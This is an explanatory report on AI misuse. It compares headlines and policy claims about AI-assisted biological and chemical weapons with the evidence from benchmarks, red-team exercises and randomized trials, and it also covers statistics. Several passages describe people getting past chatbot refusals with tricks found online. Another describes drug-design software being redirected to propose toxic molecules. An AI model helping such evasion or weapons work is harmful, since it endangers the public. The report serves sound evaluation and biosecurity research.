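# How accurate are public claims about AI misuse? Headlines and policy statements compared with the evidence

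## Four kinds of claim about AI misuse and how to check them

AI misuse is the deliberate use of artificial intelligence to cause harm, such as breaking into computers, defrauding people, spreading propaganda or working towards a weapon. It doesn't include accidents or harm that an AI system might cause without being asked to. Journalists, officials, researchers and the companies that build AI models make public claims about misuse, some alarming and some reassuring. The evidence ranges from exam-style tests of the models to police statistics. Much of the public disagreement arises because people support their claims with the wrong kind of evidence.

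In September 2026, the technology writer Mike Elgan wrote in *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI* (2026) that the danger people still discuss as a future possibility has arrived. Five days later Eric Xing, a computer scientist who heads an AI university in the United Arab Emirates, dismissed such claims. He argued that anyone who equates a computer-generated blueprint of a virus with a virus is either lying for attention or ignorant, according to IT之家's *多名研究人员称“AI末日论”存在夸大成分* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider story.

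Below the headline, though, Elgan describes attempts to develop biological weapons, and Xing was talking about the gap between a design and a physical object. Apart from the word "creating" in Elgan's headline, both could be right, because people can try to make a weapon with a chatbot's help and fail.

### What each claim asserts

| Claim | What it asserts | Invented example | Evidence it needs |
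|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model can do something in a test | "The model answers virology questions as well as a specialist" | Test results for a named model |
| Uplift | A model makes people better at a task | "Beginners with the model finish the task more often than beginners with a search engine" | A comparison of similar people with and without the model |
| Use | Someone has used AI for harm, or tried to | "A gang had a chatbot write its ransom notes" | Account logs, seized devices, court records |
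| Harm | AI caused harm, or made it more common or more severe | "Fraud losses rose because of AI" | Records of the damage, and grounds for thinking it would have been smaller without AI |

Capability claims usually rest on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring models, or on a red-team exercise, in which people play the attacker to find out what a system would let them do. Both give only indirect evidence. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that treating a benchmark score as evidence of an ability requires a prior view of what that ability consists in. Failures are even harder to interpret. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". But a model may score badly because it refused, because the tester prompted it clumsily,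 or because it had no tools. A failed test is therefore much stronger evidence that the model did not do the task under those conditions than that it cannot do it.

Testing an uplift claim requires an experiment with human participants. The standard design is a randomized controlled trial, which randomly assigns participants to work with or without AI so that researchers can attribute any difference in results to the AI. Red-team exercises seldom test uplift. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that these exercises end as soon as the harmful text appears, so they don't show whether a user could act on it. Researchers also rarely measure what the same person could have done with a web search.

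A story in TIME shows how a claim about capability can become a claim about uplift. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, brought test tubes to a White House briefing. They held ingredients for a pandemic agent, and he said a chatbot had supplied the recipe. TIME presents the test tubes as a message about how far AI had "collapsed the barriers" to such weapons. But Casagrande is an expert, so his demonstration reveals little about what a beginner could do with the recipe, or about what either an expert or a beginner could have found in a library. It may have been a fair warning about capability, but it did not measure how much AI had lowered the barriers.

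The main public source for use claims is the threat report, a company's published account of misuse it found on its own service. A good report can show that somebody tried a particular kind of misuse, but not how common such attempts are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse".

Wording matters because "use" can mean anything from a refused request to a finished weapon. Journalists covering the same report described the misuse differently. Zimmermann, in *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (2026), presented it as something that had happened. The Irish Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons and deadly pathogens* (2026) described only possible attempts. Ortutay, in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*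 (2026), was the most careful of the three and mentioned that one blocked request was for help with a grant application.

Harm claims are the hardest to support because they depend on what would have happened without AI. If a fraudster starts writing emails with a chatbot and steals as much as last year, AI was used and people were harmed, but AI may have added nothing to the losses.

So evidence for a claim in one row of the table does not automatically support the claim in the next. A model can provide information that its users could have looked up anyway or cannot put into practice. People whom a model would help may not want to hurt anyone. Those who do try may fail, or the company may block them. A lack of known attacks also does not show that models are incapable, because few people may have tried, or investigators may have missed the AI's part in an attack.

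### Uplift, baseline and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better people do a harmful or dual-use task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have. (Dual-use means useful for both good and harmful ends.) The baseline is what the same people achieve without AI, usually with ordinary internet access. Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio,

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without AI}}$$

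so that 1 means no effect and 2 means twice the performance.

In an invented trial, 5 in 100 people complete a task without AI and 10 in 100 complete it with AI. One newspaper can report that AI doubles the success rate, another that it raises the rate by five percentage points, and a third that 90% of people with AI still failed. All three are correct. The doubling is the relative change and the five points are the absolute change, and either can mislead alone. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 is also a doubling, and a rise from 50 in 100 to 55 in 100 is also five points, but a relative increase of only 10%.

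The choice of baseline can affect the measured uplift more than the model does. In an example where 10 in 100 people succeed with AI, the uplift is tenfold if the comparison group has no internet and 1 in 100 succeed. If that group has a search engine and 5 in 100 succeed, the uplift is twofold. If it can consult a patient expert and 10 in 100 succeed, there is no uplift.

A trial's result also depends partly on chance. A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that a study's data are compatible with, at a stated level such as 95%. If the invented trial had 100 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 2 points worse with AI to 12 points better. The interval for the ratio of the success rates would be roughly 0.7 to 5.6. These data do not rule out a fivefold gain, but researchers would call the result "not statistically significant", and a headline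 might turn that into "AI gives no help". With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval for the difference would narrow to about 3 to 7 points better with AI.

This is why Vaccaro and colleagues want safety studies to reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science. Missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so a study should be large enough to detect the smallest effect that would worry anyone (their example is a ratio of 5). To report safety, a team should test whether the effect falls within limits it set beforehand. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody does with it, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. That seems right for large groups, but in a group of ten, one lucky participant would produce the same result.

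"Uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several uses of the word. The research institute RAND counts any improvement in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Security Institute focuses on bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has applied the word to differences between versions of a model. Anthropic's threat report defines uplift as how much more harm occurred with AI than without it, which combines a claim about uplift with a claim about harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a developer for basing its danger thresholds on "material uplift" beyond public research and tools without giving a figure for what counts as material.

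AI can also provide uplift without raising the success rate, so a trial that measures only the success rate can miss it. For hacking, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes a better chance that an attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to attack richer and better-defended victims. If a criminal's success rate stays at 1 in 1,000 but AI lets them send ten times as many fraudulent messages, they will find ten times as many victims, other things being equal.

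Marginal risk is a broader idea than uplift. It is the danger a technology adds to what already exists, once defences are taken into account. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) summarises an influential six-step framework for assessing it, which Kapoor and colleagues wrote for openly downloadable models. An analyst names the threat, estimates the risk that exists without the models, looks at existing defences, gathers evidence of added risk, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Uplift evidence belongs in the fourth step. Even a real uplift can add little marginal risk if defenders adapt easily, though a small one can matter when they have no effective response.

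### One step and the whole task

Most serious harms require a person to complete several steps. If a project has three steps, and a person's chance of completing each one does not depend on the others, the chance of finishing the project is the product of the three chances.

| | Plan | Build | Deploy | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 30% | 5% | 2% | 3 in 10,000 |
| AI triples success at planning only | 90% | 5% | 2% | 9 in 10,000 |
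| AI doubles success at every step | 60% | 10% | 4% | 24 in 10,000 |

In the middle row, AI turns most people into competent planners. A test of planning alone would show a gain of 60 percentage points, while the chance of finishing the project rises by 0.06 points. That still triples the chance, and whether six more successes in 10,000 attempts is a small number depends on how many people try and what a success would do. The bottom row is less reassuring, because smaller gains at every step raise the chance of finishing more than a large gain at one step.

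The multiplication is also valid only if the steps are independent, which they rarely are. If everyone with the skill to build and deploy could already plan, help with planning does not increase the number of people who complete all the steps.

Xing's point about blueprints is an argument of this kind. Anselm Levskaya, a Google engineer who has built DNA synthesizers, made it in more detail in the same story, saying that a design still has to be assembled in a laboratory and put through long rounds of testing, which nobody can do at a keyboard. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes AI's biological designs as digital predictions that do no physical harm until someone produces them. The argument holds only as long as AI doesn't help with the later steps, and that needs to be tested. In October 2026 EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat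 as UK Assesses Risks* reported that the AI Security Institute had found models improving on biology questions but still struggling to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish.

### What a checkable claim states

"AI helps terrorists build weapons" is too vague to be right or wrong. To check a claim of this sort, a reader needs to know:

- which model, on what date, with which tools and with its safeguards on or off;
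- which user, since a beginner and someone with a doctorate may gain very different amounts;
- which task, and whether it is one step or the whole;
- compared with what.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has a template for reporting trial results that includes the size of the effect, its confidence interval and the length of the study. According to the paper, a claim that does not fit the template probably overreaches. A made-up example that fits is: "Over eight weeks in early 2026, beginners using [model name] completed a laboratory exercise 5 percentage points more often than beginners using only the internet (confidence interval 3 to 7 points)."

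Published research often omits these details. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited more than 18,000 papers that test language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general, and only 18.4% of full texts give the date of testing. The typical paper also tested a model well behind the best one available at the time, and that gap is growing. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a study tests GPT-4o mini, a small and dated OpenAI model, without web search or step-by-step reasoning. The abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper prints "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". No one has lied, but the headline doesn't tell readers which model was tested or how. *Frontier Lag* also cautions that a better model might fail too, so testing an older model doesn't by itself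 make a study's conclusion wrong.

The date of a claim matters because the same sentence can be false in 2023 and true in 2026. Whether "a chatbot can guide a beginner through this procedure" is true depends on which chatbots exist. The baseline also changes, because once search engines answer with AI, a comparison group with ordinary internet access is no longer a group without AI. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* recounts that Vice President Kamala Harris warned of "AI-formulated bioweapons" in 2023. Whether evidence supported such a warning at the time is a separate question from what models could do three years later. A stronger model in 2026 can show that a speaker guessed well in 2023, even if the speaker had no evidence then.

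### Verdicts, and warnings about small chances

Most claims fit one of four verdicts. A claim is accurate if it matches the evidence on both the kind and the size of the danger. It is overstated if it describes the danger as greater than the evidence supports, and understated if it describes it as smaller. It is unsupported when made if the speaker lacked adequate evidence at the time, regardless of what emerged later.

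Both September headlines are inaccurate. Elgan's is overstated, because the article supports "trying" but not "creating". The full headline of the Chinese story adds that AI cannot yet do real harm in the physical world. This understates the danger, because the story itself attributes many present-day harms to people giving AI systems instructions and cites a law professor's warning that AI could worsen cyberattacks and surveillance. Xing's own remark that a blueprint is not a virus is accurate.

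Warnings about unlikely catastrophes need more care. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that AI company leaders most fear a fast-spreading engineered pathogen, but describes this scenario as not likely, "simply a plausible one". In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the researcher Pannu declines to predict whether or when the worst will happen and argues only that it is worth preventing.

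The absence of a catastrophe does not refute claims like these. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, the probability of ten years without one is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. If the chance is 0.1% a year, that probability is about 99%, so ten years without a catastrophe favour the lower estimate by a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1. They would be strong evidence against an estimate of 50% a year, which implies a probability of about one in a thousand for such a decade. The warnings may also have prompted precautions that helped prevent a catastrophe.

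Critics can still challenge such warnings by questioning the steps on which the catastrophe depends. *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* (Belshaw, 2026) discusses a piece that does this, by Claus Wilke, a biologist who designs viruses and proteins by computer. Wilke argues that physics and biology make it unlikely that any designed virus could be both highly lethal and highly contagious. If he is right, the worst outcome is less likely, however well a model answers questions about viruses.

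## Knowledge tests and demonstrations in biology

Much of the early evidence about AI and biological or chemical weapons consists only of text. A model answers exam questions, a person asks a chatbot for advice, or a program generates a list of molecules, and nobody then makes anything. Researchers can collect such evidence cheaply and without handling dangerous material. The best-known examples have no comparison group, so they are evidence of capability rather than uplift.

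Scientists recently used AI to produce novel viruses, as Guerra (2026) notes in *Newly created viruses are a warning*. So the objection "it is only a design" doesn't apply to all AI work in biology, though it is a fair reply to the demonstrations below.

### The 2022 drug-discovery demonstration

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that uses AI to search for drugs, accepted an invitation to a Swiss conference on how new science might affect the bans on chemical and biological weapons. The organisers wanted a talk on how someone could misuse AI drug discovery. To find out, chief executive Sean Ekins and senior scientist Fabio Urbina ran an experiment. They published it with two arms-control specialists in March 2022, as a short commentary in a scientific journal.

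The company's software invents molecules and scores each one on its predicted properties. Normally a molecule gains points for acting on a disease target and loses points for predicted toxicity. The team rewarded toxicity instead and steered the search towards a known nerve agent. In less than six hours the program generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold, according to Ekins's slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, which reproduce the commentary's first page. The results included the nerve agent itself, many other known chemical weapons and many new molecules predicted to be more toxic than any publicly known agent. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the work needed only some programming, open data and a 2015 Mac.

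A statistical model predicted the toxicity figures from each molecule's structure. Nobody synthesised or tested any of the molecules. Ekins and Urbina even decided not to narrow the list by computer, because they worried that they had already crossed an ethical line. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI drug design, correctly states that the team showed how easily someone can redirect such software and how many candidates it then generates, but not that any particular candidate is toxic. The known weapons on the list are some evidence that the search was working, since the team had not entered the nerve agent's exact structure. They don't show how many of the other molecules would be poisonous, or whether a chemist could make them.

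Some specialists doubted that the result mattered much for weapons. A month after publication, von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, agreed that the experiment was easy but said everyone in computational drug design already knew that a program built to avoid toxicity can also be used to find it. He argued that toxicity is only one of the properties a weapon needs. The models of the time could not reliably predict whether a molecule could be made at a reasonable cost or would be stable enough to use. He also saw no reason for an attacker to want a new nerve agent, since the old ones are lethal enough and the existing antidotes would work against both.

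Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022) made a milder version of this argument in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*. They work at or with the Swiss laboratory that co-organises the conference, and one of them had co-written the original commentary. They called the result a wake-up call, but pointed out that making the traditional agents, which chemists already know how to do, is easier than working out how to make a new one. If so, the software sped up a step that was not an obstacle. But Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University told Scientific American that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development.

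Public accounts claimed more than the experiment showed. King's College London, where one co-author worked, announced the study under the title *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), but the team had created only a list of molecules. Tech Brew (2022) wrote that such algorithms "can easily be inverted to develop bioweapons" and that the program was "spitting out deadly designs". The molecules were candidate chemical weapons, not bioweapons, and nobody knew whether they were deadly. The work also drew officials' attention, and Ekins lists a White House briefing, several talks to defence and arms-control bodies and a telephone call from the FBI.

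The 2022 experiment's figure of 40,000 toxic molecules was still in headlines in September 2026, when the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review* ran a story under a title that translates roughly as "The day AI gives birth to biological weapons: the shock of 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours". The original English headline had mentioned only the "specter" of such weapons. The figures are right, but the Japanese title omits that the toxicity was only predicted, and it presents an old chemistry result as evidence about biological weapons. It was accurate to say in 2022 that drug-design software could be used to propose candidate poisons, but the claim that it can create weapons was unsupported when it was made, and citing the same experiment again adds no evidence for it.

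### The 2023 classroom exercise

The next widely cited demonstration was Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* Three groups of three or four people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The participants were students and instructors from a course on biological and other risks. Those with graduate training in science did not take part. The groups could use several weaker chatbots and GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, with a limit of 25 questions for GPT-4.

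Within the hour, the chatbots had named four viruses, pointed to published laboratory methods and discussed how to obtain missing materials and skills. Soice and colleagues judged that an expert would have picked the same viruses and methods. They concluded in their abstract that chatbots "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" once scientists have credibly identified such agents, even to people with little laboratory experience.

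Soice and colleagues are more cautious in the body of the paper, where they write that chatbots could not yet walk a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. One of the four viruses would certainly start a pandemic if released, but they considered it out of reach for non-scientists. They thought the more accessible viruses were unlikely to start one even if released. The laboratory work was beyond the students' skills, and the students ran out of time before asking a chatbot to take them through it. The chatbots also failed to mention an important requirement for making one of the viruses. The researchers noticed the omission, but a beginner might not have.

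The exercise had no control group, so it could not measure uplift. A fair comparison would have given similar students the same hour with the internet and no chatbot. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices, so the exercise didn't isolate the chatbots' contribution. Soice and colleagues acknowledge that it was a qualitative classroom exercise without detailed records.

At the time, nobody knew how such a comparison would have turned out. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse (2023)*, a paper from the same month, called it "an open question" whether chatbots taught dual-use topics better than search engines did. It also gave reasons to expect they could. A chatbot can combine many sources, adjust an explanation to a beginner and bring up things the user didn't know to ask about. The paper's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult whose biological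 weapons failed. One hypothesis is that its lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, misunderstood something basic about the material he was working with, and a search engine would have been little help to him if he didn't know he had made a mistake.

The exercise gives much better evidence about safeguards. Two groups got past the chatbots' occasional refusals with tricks they had found online, and the third met no refusals. Showing that a safeguard can fail doesn't require a control group, because one failure is enough. So Soice and colleagues had good reason to ask that outside specialists test new models before release. But their forecast about wide access to pandemic agents went well beyond their observation that non-scientists could collect relevant information in an hour.

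Some of the press coverage was less alarmist. In the same month, Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023) quoted Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who conceived the exercise, on how many people even a mild pandemic virus could kill. It reported that would-be virus makers could turn to commercial chatbots for coaching, but also noted that designing a virus on a screen is different from making one in a laboratory and releasing it.

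### The Virology Capabilities Test

By 2025, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, had built a far more careful test with the Center for AI Safety and other partners. The Virology Capabilities Test was meant to cover what virologists learn in the lab and from colleagues but seldom find in textbooks. Each question describes an experiment, often with a photograph, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

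In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, one of the test's developers explains how the team made it. Sixty-eight virologists submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. The team then gave the questions to non-experts with a search engine and removed any the non-experts could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The team also excluded a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

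For comparison, virologists answered questions chosen to match the specialities they had declared. They could use the internet and still averaged 22.1%.

| | Score | Position among the virologists |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 43.8% | ahead of 94% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81st percentile |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75th percentile |
| Virologists, in their own specialities | 22.1% on average | |

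The 94% figure is the share of virologists whom o3 beat on the questions both had answered. It is easily mistaken for o3's score, but o3 got more than half of the whole test wrong. Newer models from OpenAI and Google have kept a wide lead over the virologists.

The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on after review. SecureBio interprets the experts' low average as a sign that individual experts are worse than expected at guessing that consensus, while models trained on the writing of a whole field are good at it. In a few cases the models consistently disagreed with the key, which led the team to wonder how to grade answers once experts are no longer a reliable standard. Virologists also normally show colleagues the pictures when an experiment fails, so a model that beats a lone expert has not necessarily beaten a laboratory. But a would-be attacker may have no colleagues to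 ask, and could gain more from such a model than a professional would.

Such an attacker would first have to get far enough to have a failed experiment worth describing. SecureBio accepts part of this objection but replies that tutorials, manuals and the same chatbots can get a beginner that far. That is plausible, but the test can't show whether it is true, because no beginner used a model in it.

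Press accounts from April and May 2025 differed mainly in how they described what the models had done. The Center for AI Safety, which helped build the test, gave a reasonable summary in its *AI Safety Newsletter #52*, writing that the results suggest AI has surpassed experts in "practical virology knowledge". The headline of OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents and hazards, doesn't mention a test, but the entry's summary refers to "lab troubleshooting tests".

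eWeek reported that AI had "outperformed expert virologists in specialized laboratory tasks". This is wrong, as are other accounts that had AI beating experts "in the lab". The models answered questions about laboratory work. They did not handle a sample, and neither did the virologists while they were taking the test. Someone who read only that sentence could reasonably conclude that AI had done experiments better than scientists.

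TIME had exclusive early access to the study, and its article *NEW LAB PARTNER* described the test correctly in its text. But the introduction said that "nonexperts could also weaponize the models to create catastrophic bioweapons". The study included no non-experts using AI and no weapons, so TIME based a claim about uplift on a result about capability. The word "could" makes the claim hard to call false, but the test scores did not support it. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a co-author of the study, was more careful in the same article. He said the results made him a "little nervous" because virtually anyone now had access to a virology expert that would not judge them.

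### Whether the tests measure weapons risk

Two months later Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), which examined how eight AI developers tested their models for biological risk. It found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than the two other common benchmarks. One of those mostly resembles a science quiz. The other includes a section in which models look for errors added to published laboratory instructions, although a real attacker could look up the correct version.

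Models soon reached near-perfect scores on most of these benchmarks, which can therefore no longer distinguish somewhat dangerous models from very dangerous ones. Ho and Berg also argue that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little danger, but a high score is ambiguous because it is unclear how much of real laboratory work the questions capture. A low score is reassuring only if the testers got the model's best performance.

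Outsiders could not judge much of the remaining testing. Ho and Berg give the example of an Anthropic trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. The company published a baseline score of 25% for people with only the internet, and set its threshold for significant added risk at five times the baseline, or 125%. That threshold makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic had not published the scale. Developers have a good reason to withhold details that might help an attacker, but the range of a score is unlikely to help one. They also have an incentive to test lightly, since a worrying result brings extra work and delay. As far as Ho and Berg could tell, four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk.

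Sceptics object more fundamentally that written tests leave out the hard parts of making a weapon. One is manual skill, which people acquire by doing experiments and only laboratory trials can measure. Another is access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up without attracting attention. Ho and Berg agree that the tests hardly cover either, but they are less sure that these obstacles are decisive. The virologists whose discussions they consulted do not single out manual skill as the main barrier, and many people already work in suitable laboratories.

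They conclude that existing tests "do not provide strong evidence that LLMs can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons" (LLMs are large language models). They add that this is largely because the tests show so little, and that what the tests do show makes the danger plausible. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding precautions that spring. An official who cites the tests as proof that amateurs can now build weapons overstates them, as does a commentator who takes the lack of strong evidence as a sign that the danger is small.

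### The comparison with search engines

According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, early sceptics held that a chatbot could give criminals nothing that a search engine did not already offer. Jasper Götting, a SecureBio researcher who worked on the virology test, replied in the article that getting all the information in one answer is very different from "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself".

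The design of his test supports that reply better than the argument does. The team had removed every question that non-experts could answer with a web search, so a model that was only a convenient search engine should have done badly. The leading model scored 43.8%. This refutes the idea that models merely retrieve what anyone could look up, though it doesn't prove that a beginner could use the answers.

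The sceptics also misjudged the speed of change. On most of the biology benchmarks that Ho and Berg reviewed, models scored below human experts in early 2023 and clearly above them two years later. On the virology test, the first model to beat the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024. Nobody knew this for another year, because the test did not yet exist. The "search engine" view was therefore defensible when the MIT students did their exercise but wrong by early 2024, and published evidence contradicted it from April 2025. The test's developers had set out to learn whether models could match virologists, and were surprised to find that models had passed them a year earlier.

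High scores had not yet changed how virologists worked. SecureBio asked some of the participants about models that matched their own performance. All of them said they did not use such models in their work, though almost all expected that doing so would make them much more productive.

Models also continued to fall short on more demanding design tests. In early 2026 Anthropic ran another SecureBio test on its model Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to design DNA fragments that would assemble correctly in a laboratory and also pass the safety checks suppliers run on orders. According to Transformer, every model tested could meet one requirement or the other, but none could reliably meet both.

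## Planning trials and the safety decisions companies based on them

A test score is evidence of a model's knowledge. To find out whether that knowledge helps people, researchers give a model to some participants but not others and compare their work. In the trials that AI companies have relied on, participants worked only at a desk. They wrote attack plans, worked out laboratory procedures or answered biology questions, and specialists graded the text. These trials can measure uplift only for the planning part of a weapons project.

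### The first trials, with models from 2023

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) report a red-team exercise they ran at RAND with chatbots from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played groups such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. Each team had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan for a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and the other two had the internet and a chatbot. Eight specialists in biology and security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

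Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and teams without one 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if the chatbots made no difference, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough for an attacker to carry out. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not usefully assist with planning a biological attack.

Twelve teams are too few to rule out a meaningful benefit from chatbots. The 95% confidence interval implied by the published figures runs from a little over one point worse with a chatbot to about 0.8 points better, and 0.8 points would be a sizeable gain for teams that averaged 3.5 without one. The chatbots also had their safeguards on, and one refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to Google. The exercise is therefore weak evidence of how much that model could have helped without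 refusals.

Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. In one of the scenarios, RAND added three teams that all had chatbots. Two knew little about biology or chatbots, and they had the lowest and third-lowest scores of all 15 teams. The third, whose members were skilled at getting round a chatbot's refusals, had the highest score. But that team relied mostly on academic papers, and its plan did not go through a round of discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

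RAND announced the result in broader terms. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that RAND concluded language models do not add to the danger of a biological attack by terrorists or other non-state groups. Walsh comments that this may be an overstatement because the teams only wrote plans. Mouton's public comments were more careful. DailyAI quoted him as saying that today's models do not close the knowledge gap, but that this "doesn't preclude the possibility" that later ones will.

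OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, published a few days later. Rocco Casagrande, the scientist who had taken test tubes to the White House the year before, was a co-author. This time there was a comparison group. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course, then randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. They had up to five hours for five research tasks, which covered the stages of a biological attack from first idea to release. Each task concerned a different agent, so that nobody would come away with a complete recipe. The graders didn't know who had used the model.

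The experts with GPT-4 had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get past its refusals.

Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. On completeness, experts scored 0.82 points higher with the model and students 0.41. Neither group worked faster with it. None of the differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI summed up the result as "at most a mild uplift".

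### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. The rule keeps false alarms down, but a small trial can miss a real effect.

On one of OpenAI's five tasks, for example, one of the 25 experts without GPT-4 (4%) reached an accuracy of 8 out of 10, the level that OpenAI treated as a reason for concern. Four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 (16%) did. If GPT-4 made no difference, and the same five people would have reached that level in either group, chance would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about one time in six. The result is therefore not statistically significant, but it is also what one would expect if GPT-4 really quadrupled the success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 4% to 16%, a trial would need roughly 95 people in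 each group, rather than 25.

OpenAI also made the test stricter than usual because it compared the groups on several measures and tasks, and each added comparison makes a "significant" result by luck more likely. With ten independent comparisons and no real effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The company used the Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy that divides the 5% limit by the number of comparisons, so each of ten comparisons would have to pass a limit of 0.5%. In a footnote, OpenAI adds that the difference would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy, because it would not have needed the correction.

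The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticized that footnote, arguing that OpenAI should not have applied the correction, that groups of 25 were very small, and that failing to find a difference can never prove there isn't one. The correction guards against picking out a lucky result, but it is harder to defend here because total accuracy is the obvious thing to measure. Accuracy also rose with GPT-4 on almost every task in both groups, whereas chance differences should go in both directions. OpenAI itself wrote that in this field a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm, and Vaccaro and colleagues later made the same argument for safety studies in general.

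The trial does not support the words "at most" in OpenAI's summary. The company said the trial could detect only very large effects, so it cannot show that the true effect is mild. Some coverage omitted even the mild uplift. The headline of *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, continues "Study finds GPT-4 no more risky than online search", and the article calls the added risk "negligible". Both statements understate the trial's findings.

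A better argument for calm, independent of the significance test, was that biological terrorism had remained very rare even though dangerous information was easy to find. OpenAI's staff were surprised by how much of it a quick web search already turned up, yet Mouton and colleagues count 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years, or about 0.02%. If hardly anyone used the available information, something else must have been holding attackers back, perhaps a lack of skill or laboratory access, and more accurate answers would add little to the danger. This is plausible, but a desk trial can't test it, and it would stop being reassuring if models began to help attackers overcome the real obstacle.

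In December 2024, researchers from Stanford University, the AI companies Cohere and Mistral, and several other organisations reviewed the published evidence on AI and biological risk. They looked at how harm could come from language models that supply information and plans, and from specialised AI tools that design biological material. They found the research immature, often speculative and weak in its methods, and concluded that current models and tools did not pose an immediate risk. This was a fair reading at the time, because the main trials with a comparison group had used models from 2023 and found no significant effect.

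The word "current" in the review's conclusion soon went out of date, though. The review appeared in conference proceedings in June 2025, a month after Anthropic published a trial that found a much larger effect. The review's evidence doesn't cover models from 2025 or 2026. Its criticism of weak methods has held up better, and applies equally to alarming and reassuring studies.

### How capability thresholds work

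Meanwhile, AI companies had begun to specify in advance how dangerous a model could become before they would add safeguards. Anthropic did this in its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework. Both documents set capability thresholds, which describe dangerous abilities that the company tests each new model for. The company promises stronger safeguards for any model that has one of these abilities.

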